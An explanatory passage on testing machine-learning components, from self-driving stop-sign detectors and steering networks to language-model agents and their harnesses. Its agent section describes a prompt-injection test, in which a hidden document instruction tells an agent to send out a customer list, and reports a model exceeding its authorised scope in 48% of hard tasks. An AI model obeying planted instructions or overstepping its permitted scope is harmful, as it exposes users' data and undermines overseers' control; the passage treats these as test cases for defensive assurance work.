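| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 seconds | Bicycle | None, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 seconds | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

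When the software did recognise the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The car had been travelling at about 44 mph, so she was roughly 110 metres away when it first detected her. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The sensors would have passed a component test that checked only whether they had found an object. The labels would have failed a test, but an engineer might have considered the errors tolerable, since a car should avoid vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects alike. The wrong labels became so dangerous because of how the tracking software handled them, and the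 one-second delay then took up most of the remaining time.

A fairly cheap integration test could have exposed the tracking fault. Testers could feed the tracker the correct positions of a person crossing the road, with a label that changes every half second, and compare the predicted path with the one for a constant label. The two paths should be nearly the same. The test can run without a camera, road or pedestrian, but someone must first recognize that changing labels are a hazard.

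The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its drivers. An integration test would not have fixed these problems, though a better risk assessment might have led Uber to run one.

### Connecting the levels by injecting errors

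Component tests measure how often the detector errs, and system tests show what the car does. Error injection connects the two by putting errors like those measured in component tests into a simulation of the car. For the stop-sign detector, it has four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled video sequences and record every missed sign, false sign, position error and delay, along with the weather and the distance to the sign.
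2. Build a statistical model of the errors, including how likely one miss is to follow another.
3. Simulate the car without the detector. The simulator knows where every sign is, so it can pass the true positions to the object database after altering them according to the error model.
4. Run many approaches and count how often the car overruns the stop line.

The simulator doesn't have to draw realistic images for the detector, so the runs are faster and don't depend on how closely its graphics resemble a real road.

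The second step matters most. As before, the car needs 3 detections in 10 frames and may lose 1 sign in 20,000, and the detector misses 5% of frames. A simple error model uses two probabilities, the chance of a miss after a detection and the chance of a miss after another miss. Changing them changes how long the misses last without changing the 5%:

| How the misses occur | Chance of a miss after a miss | Signs lost |
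|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 1.6 in a billion |
| In runs averaging 2 frames | 50% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| In runs averaging 5 frames | 80% | About 1 in 66 |

At 10 frames a second, runs of errors 2 frames long last a fifth of a second, yet they are enough to put the car 20 times over its limit. The component test therefore has to record the order of the errors, which a table of average scores leaves out.

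Injection also makes it practical to study rare errors. Suppose a pattern of misses occurs in 1 approach in 2,000. The team can force it to occur in every simulated approach and correct for its rarity afterwards. If the car overruns the line in 20 of 400 such approaches, or 5%, this pattern causes an overrun in about 1 approach in 40,000. Waiting for the pattern to appear by chance would take about 120,000 approaches to produce three overruns. Adding the results for all the patterns gives an estimate for the car:

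*P*(overrun) = Σₖ *P*(pattern *k*) × *P*(overrun | pattern *k*).

The estimate accounts only for conditions in the recordings, so if they contain no rainy nights, the error model won't cover them. Errors in different sensors may also share a cause. Fog can blind a camera and weaken a laser scanner at the same time, so injecting their errors separately would make the pair seem more reliable than it is. The method is even weaker for a steering network, because the network's errors depend on where its earlier errors have taken the car, and recordings of good driving don't contain those positions.

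The team can check the error model by running the real detector in a smaller number of full-system tests and logging its output. If misses last 5 frames on average in the model but 8 in the car, the injected errors are too mild, and the team has to correct the model and repeat the simulations. Once the two match, the vehicle team can also lengthen the simulated runs of misses until the car reaches its limit, which gives the detector's developers a maximum run length to test against on their own.

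## What can be done when the component cannot be tested alone?

The stop-sign detector is easy to test alone because anyone can compare its boxes with the signs in an image. Many learned components have no output that can be checked this way. A network that turns camera images straight into steering commands never outputs the position of the lane, so testers can't check whether it has located the lane correctly. They have to test it as part of a larger system, where they have less control over its inputs. Its safety requirements stay the same, and the team still has to show that the tests covered them.

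### Obstacles to testing alone

| Obstacle | Example | Smallest assembly that usually works |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful interface | One network does everything from camera image to steering angle, so there is no separate lane detector to test | The whole network, steering a model of the car |
| No output that anyone can judge | Several steering angles would be safe for the same image | The same assembly, judged by where the car goes |
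| Inputs that depend on the component's own actions | A steering error changes the next image | The component in a closed loop with models of the car and road |
| No access | A supplier delivers a sealed camera unit with the detector inside | The sealed unit on a test bench |
| A requirement on a sequence of actions | An office assistant must never pay the same invoice twice | The model with the software that carries out and records its actions |

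An obstacle often rules out component tests for one requirement but not for another. Nobody can say which steering angle is right for an image, but a team can still run the steering network alone to measure how long it takes to process a frame on the car's computer. The team can also check that the network returns a valid angle for a black frame, and that slightly darkening a frame barely changes the angle. The team should therefore record obstacles separately for each requirement, because recording one for the whole component could lead it to skip tests it could have run.

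When the carmaker lacks the access to test the detector alone, the obstacle is commercial, because the supplier can still do so. The carmaker can send the supplier its requirements and a list of conditions, and ask for the results under each one. The carmaker should also provide some of the test images. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy requires test data to be separate from training data, and a carmaker that doesn't know what the supplier trained on can ensure this only by using newly taken photographs.

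If the supplier refuses, the carmaker can feed video into the sealed unit and read the detections it sends to the rest of the car. These tests run in real time, so the 59,900 approaches needed for the strict stop-sign requirement would take about a week at ten seconds each, which is slow but feasible. Showing the video on a screen in front of the lens is simpler, but no ordinary screen is bright enough to reproduce low sun.

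### Moving up a level

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to integrate components in steps, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives advice on simulation, physical tests and monitors. A team can combine them into one procedure:

1. Record why an isolated test fails for each requirement.
2. Move up to the smallest assembly that removes the obstacle.
3. Keep the component's requirements, operating conditions and AI properties as the coverage list.
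4. Add probes that record what enters and leaves the component.
5. Build scenarios that force the conditions a component test would have set directly.
6. Log which conditions the component actually met.
7. Deal with whatever remains uncovered by restricting the system's use, monitoring it or redesigning it.

For the first step, the safety-argument templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a useful form of record. They list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the car left its lane. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false, and insufficient test coverage is one of their examples. A missing component test is an undercutting defeater. Recording it in the safety case gives reviewers a specific doubt to resolve, and they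 can see whether the higher-level tests have resolved it.

The assembly in the second step should be small because every extra part can hide errors or cause failures of its own. For example, a steering network needs a car to steer, but the car doesn't need a navigation system or a finished dashboard.

Teams can easily overlook the sixth step. A scenario file describes what the testers meant to happen, but a self-driving car may not end up in the situation they planned.

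### A network that steers from camera images

Suppose a network receives 10 images a second and steers a car at 72 km/h. The car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane in at least 95% of runs under each listed condition. A real limit would be much stricter, but this one keeps the numbers small. The smallest suitable assembly consists of the network, a simulated camera, a model of the car's steering and tyres, and a road. A simple program holds the speed constant.

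The coverage list includes recovery from off-centre positions. The car rarely drifts under a good network, so testers have to move it off centre themselves, either by starting it half a metre to one side or by briefly overriding the steering. By the formula used earlier for drift, a steering error of 1 degree for half a second moves a car at this speed about 0.3 metres sideways and leaves it pointing 3.7 degrees away from the lane. If the network then steers straight ahead instead of back, the car crosses the 1-metre limit about half a second later.

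The probes record each image, the steering angle, and the car's position and heading. The team also needs a measurable definition of each condition to tell from the log whether the network encountered it. For example, "low sun in a bend" might mean that the sun is within 15 degrees of the camera's line of sight for at least one second while the car is turning.

The team plans 59 runs for each condition, each on a different stretch of road. These results are invented:

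| Condition | Runs planned | Runs that met the condition | Car left its lane | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road on a clear day | 59 | 59 | 0 | Pass |
| Sharp bend with low sun ahead | 59 | 41 | 0 | Inconclusive |
| Faded lane markings | 59 | 22 | 0 | Inconclusive |
| Heavy rain at night | 59 | 0 | – | No evidence |
| Start half a metre off centre | 59 | 59 | 6 | Fail |

The team ran all 295 scenarios, so a report based on the plan would show 100% coverage. According to the log, only 181 runs, or 61%, met the conditions they were meant to test. In 18 of the low-sun runs, the bend turned the camera away from the sun too soon. In 37 of the runs with faded markings, the scenario generator had faded the line on only one side of the lane, which left the network a clear line to follow. The simulator could darken the scene and draw rain, but it couldn't draw headlights reflecting off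 wet tarmac, so the team rejected all the runs for rain at night.

The team can judge a condition only from the runs that met it. With 41 successful runs in low sun, it can claim about 93% reliability instead of 95%, and with 22 on faded markings, only 87%. The testers can easily add runs of both kinds, because they can move the sun and fade both lines. The team should retrain the network to address the six failures from an off-centre start. It then has to repeat the tests in the other rows as well, because new training data for one risk can affect the network's behaviour in others.

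Rain at night needs a different treatment until the team has a better simulator or enough track tests:

- **Restricting use.** The carmaker could exclude heavy rain at night from the operational design domain, much as Hawkins suggests limiting the stop-sign system to a certain level of fog. The car would then need enough time to hand over to the driver or stop when the rain gets worse.
- **Monitoring.** A separate program could check the car's position and take over the steering before the car leaves its lane. It would need a source of position that works in heavy rain at night, so another camera might not help.
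- **Redesign.** Developers could replace the network with one that outputs the lane's position and a conventional program that steers by it. Testers could then compare the position with the true one in each image, which would make component tests possible again.

A monitor that acts at a fixed distance from the centre would work badly. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds to react and can then slow the car's sideways movement by 2.5 metres per second each second. If the car is moving sideways at speed *u*, it needs

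*d* = 0.3*u* + *u*² / (2 × 2.5)

metres to stop drifting. At 1.3 metres per second, as in the recovery test, *d* is about 0.73 metres, so the monitor has to act by the time the car is 0.27 metres off centre. At 0.2 metres per second, it could wait until 0.93 metres. A fixed limit of 0.27 metres would be safe in both cases, but the monitor would take over during ordinary driving.

TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the learned component ends up behaving like the limiter, and the developers lose the benefit of using machine learning. For systems that can't change course instantly, TR 5469 suggests methods from control theory that calculate the set of states from which a conventional controller can still keep the system safe. The formula above is a simple case of this calculation. The monitor also needs component tests, which are easier because its inputs are a few numbers instead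 of an image.

An easier redesign is to train the steering network to output the lane's position as well as the steering angle. Testers can then check whether the network locates the lane correctly, but this is weak evidence about steering, because the network could output the right position with a bad angle.

### Replay, stubs, simulation and hardware

The team in the example used closed-loop simulation, but there are other ways to supply a component with inputs and respond to its outputs.

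| Means | What responds to the component's outputs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-data replay | Nothing | Comparing versions of the software on identical inputs | Loses validity once the car would have moved differently |
| Stubs | Simple programs in place of neighbouring parts | Sending late, wrong or rare messages on purpose | May behave better than the real parts |
| Closed-loop simulation | Models of the car and its surroundings | Many runs in rare or dangerous conditions | Only as good as the models |
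| Hardware in the loop | Real computers, sensors or actuators in artificial surroundings | Finding timing, wiring and sensor faults | Runs in real time and needs special equipment |
| Physical trials | The real car on a track or road | Finding unforeseen effects and checking the simulator | Few runs, less control and some risk |

Replay fails because the recording doesn't change in response to the network's outputs. Suppose the recorded driver went straight and the network under test steers half a degree to the left. At 72 km/h, the car would be about 16 centimetres off the recorded path after half a second, 65 centimetres after one second and 2.6 metres after two, which is well into the next lane. As the two paths separate, the recorded images no longer match those the network would have received if it had been driving, so its outputs don't show how it would have driven.

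Testers can set a limit on this divergence and ignore any results after the replay exceeds it. With a limit of 20 centimetres, this replay is useful for just over half a second, or about five images. For the stop-sign detector, replay is valid until the car would have braked differently from the recorded one. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared while the recorded car keeps its speed, the two are 6 metres apart after two seconds. Other road users cause a similar problem, because a recorded driver behind the car won't react to its braking. Replay can show that a new version acts differently, but the team needs a closed-loop test to find out whether the difference is dangerous.

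**Stubs** let testers leave out parts of the car that aren't ready or aren't relevant. If the steering network takes instructions from a navigation system, a stub could send "turn left" 50 metres before each junction. But if the real system sometimes sends the instruction a second late, a car travelling at 72 km/h will be only 30 metres from the junction when it arrives. The testers should measure the delays in the real system and include them in the stub, then repeat some of the tests with the real navigation system in place.

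Simulation and hardware tests reveal different faults. Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart in a fully virtual environment and in a laboratory, where the real cart drove on rollers in front of printed panels. Two faults described earlier, the detector's failure to recognise a printed car and the full stop after a single brake signal, appeared only in the laboratory. So did a third, in which the laser scanner sometimes missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot.

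They concluded that the bought-in equipment didn't behave as the team had assumed. A simulator built on the same assumptions couldn't have revealed this. The simulator also covered only the part of the laser scan within 15 degrees of straight ahead, because simulating the full scan was too slow.

The laboratory was small, so the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow and stop. The cart's distance readings then varied widely, although the sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances they were meant for. Some of the laboratory faults may therefore be due more to the room than to the cart, and the team would have needed a full-size test to tell which ones.

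TR 5469 recommends running the same scenarios at several levels of assembly, first with the model on a development computer, then with the finished software, and then with that software on the real hardware. This reduces the number of physical tests and helps locate faults. If the steering network keeps the car in its lane in the first two setups but lets it drift in the third, the cause is probably a delay or a difference in how the car's computer stores numbers.

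### How to establish that a simulator is credible

A steering network may pass in simulation because the simulated road was too easy. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists four attributes to assess before relying on a simulator: fitness for purpose, capability, correctness and accuracy.

Whether a simulator is fit for purpose depends on what the test has to show. A car that never drives at night doesn't need a camera model that works in the dark. The simulator in the steering example was unfit for rainy nights but may have been good enough for bends.

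Capability is the extent to which the tests reveal faults. The team can measure it by making copies of the network with known defects, such as a constant steering error or a delay of 0.2 seconds, and counting how many the simulated tests detect. If the car stays in its lane in every run with the delayed network, the scenarios may be too easy to reveal a real delay.

Engineers can check a simulation program's correctness by comparing its output with results they can calculate separately. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles and its front wheels turned by 2 degrees should follow a circle with a radius of about 77 metres at low speed. If the simulated car follows a different circle, or the circle changes when the program uses smaller time steps, the software has a mistake. Passing this check doesn't show that the tyre model resembles real tyres.

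Checking a simulator's accuracy requires measurements from the real world. TR 5469 suggests checking the models of the sensors, the car and the surroundings separately, then in combination. This order matters because errors can cancel each other out. A simulated car with too much grip and slow steering might follow the right path through one bend, but the wrong path at a higher speed. A test of the whole simulator in that bend wouldn't reveal either error.

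The team can use the network itself to compare the simulator's camera model with the real camera. They photograph a stretch of road, build the same stretch in the simulator and give the network both sets of images. If its steering angle differs between the two sets by 0.6 degrees, always in the same direction, that is enough to take even a slow car a metre off course in four seconds.

The team should then subtract the simulator's error from the pass mark. If track tests show that the car strays up to 0.2 metres further in reality than in simulation, a limit of 1 metre on the road becomes 0.8 metres in the simulator. The correction holds only in conditions like those on the track, so one measured in dry weather doesn't apply to a simulated test in rain.

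### Agents built on language models

A language model produces text, and an agent is a program that uses the model to choose actions, such as searching files or sending a payment. The surrounding software, often called a harness, carries out each action, gives the model the result and prompts it for the next action. The model's inputs therefore depend on its earlier choices, as a steering network's do. Many safety requirements also apply to the whole sequence of actions, which Mirto and colleagues call a trajectory.

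The survey *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, first released July 2026) argues that assurance about an agent's components does not provide assurance about its trajectories. Tests can exercise every tool and still miss tools used in the wrong order, unsafe intermediate states or failed attempts to recover.

Suppose an office agent pays an invoice, but the payment service takes too long to confirm, so the agent tries again and pays twice. The service paid the right amount each time, and retrying after a timeout is often sensible, so each component could pass its own tests. The requirement to pay each invoice once applies only to the whole sequence.

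Error rates don't combine simply. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of getting them all right if its errors are independent (0.99²⁰). The true figure could be higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, or lower if one mistake leads to others.

The argument is based on a synthesis of 262 papers, not an experiment. One reviewer screened the papers, and Mirto and colleagues did not grade their quality. They counted 105 papers that deal mainly with how agents behave during a task, but only 14 that deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid as the agent and its surroundings change. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence about trajectories from deployed agents, and that engineers of physical control systems already face several of the same problems. Mirto and colleagues see three differences in agents: the range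 of possible actions is open-ended, components communicate in natural language without a formal specification, and memory changes the agent's behaviour over time.

The conclusion is right for any requirement that depends on what the model chooses to do, but it is too strong if it includes requirements that conventional software enforces. If the payment service rejects a second payment for the same invoice number, and the agent has no other way to pay, tests of the service can support the claim that the agent never pays an invoice twice. Enforcing the requirement in the service is the redesign option from the procedure, and it is often cheaper than thousands of test runs.

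### How the harness changes a test

Even a test intended to measure only the model also measures the harness. The organisation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives one model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

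| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same high setting, changing the harness added 45 points. Even with no reasoning effort, the model scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

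OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI benefits from higher scores and recommends its own software in the article, but ARC Prize's later measurements support the main point. Scores don't give a fair comparison between models if the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in one harness with Sol's 7.8% in the other.

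ARC-AGI-3 tests capability in games with fixed rules and harmless consequences, so its scores don't show whether either harness makes an agent safer. But the results do show that a test result applies to a particular combination of model, harness and settings. A team that changes any of these can't assume that an earlier safety result still holds.

One of the changes that OpenAI describes could affect safety directly. The official harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If an office agent used such a harness, the model could lose a user's early instruction not to delete any files. A short test would not reveal this. Testers would have to give the instruction early, continue past the limit and then give the agent a reason to delete a file.

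### Testing whole sequences of actions

The procedure for the steering network also works for agents. The smallest suitable assembly is the model and its real harness, with simulated tools. These tools need realistic faults, because a payment service that always responds immediately would never cause the double payment. The probes record every action, its result and the contents of the agent's memory. The testers force conditions such as a timeout halfway through a task.

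A log of which runs met the test condition can change the estimated failure rate. Suppose testers hide an instruction in one of the documents an agent may read, telling it to send out the customer list. They run the task 200 times and the agent obeys 6 times, an apparent failure rate of 3%. If the log shows that the agent opened the document in only 120 runs, the failure rate in those runs is 5%.

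OpenAI used a requirement of this type to test whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Sol was tested without its production safeguards, so 48% isn't the failure rate of the product. The strength of the evidence from Astra's 0% depends on the number of runs. If there were 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

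### Component tests that remain useful

Mirto and colleagues still regard component tests as essential for the parts of an agent that behave consistently. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, January 2026) describes many such tests. It starts from six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. For each risk, it assigns tests to the filters that enforce rules, the software that builds prompts and finds documents, or the product as a whole.

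Together, the two sources support component tests like these:

| Component | Useful test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Send forbidden requests and harmless ones that look similar, and count the mistakes | Whether the agent can reach a forbidden result by permitted steps |
| Document search | Check that known questions return the right documents | Whether the model uses them correctly |
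| Prompt-building code | Check that every instruction is present and complete | Whether the model follows the instructions |
| Tools | Send invalid, late and repeated requests | Whether the agent uses the tools in a safe order |
| Language model | Repeat the same single decision many times | How its errors combine over a long task |

Failures in these tests are quick to find and easy to trace. If the prompt-building code drops an instruction, a unit test can reveal the omission in less than a second, whereas testers who saw only the agent's final action might blame the model.

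Zhou applied the framework to an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. This single case, described by one author, shows how a team might organise the tests, but not how many faults they would find. Zhou also suggests shadow deployment, in which the model runs alongside the existing process and the team records its outputs without acting on them. This works well for a model that answers separate questions, as Zhou's assistant does. For an agent that takes actions, it has the same weakness as replay, because once the agent chooses a different action from the person doing the real work, the team sees only the results of the person's choice.

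Zhou also recommends that the team repeat a fixed set of regression tests whenever the model, prompts, search method or a large part of the documents changes. An agent with lasting memory needs more runs of these tests, because its behaviour can change between releases. The team can save copies of the memory after a day, a month and a year of use, and start the same tests from each copy.
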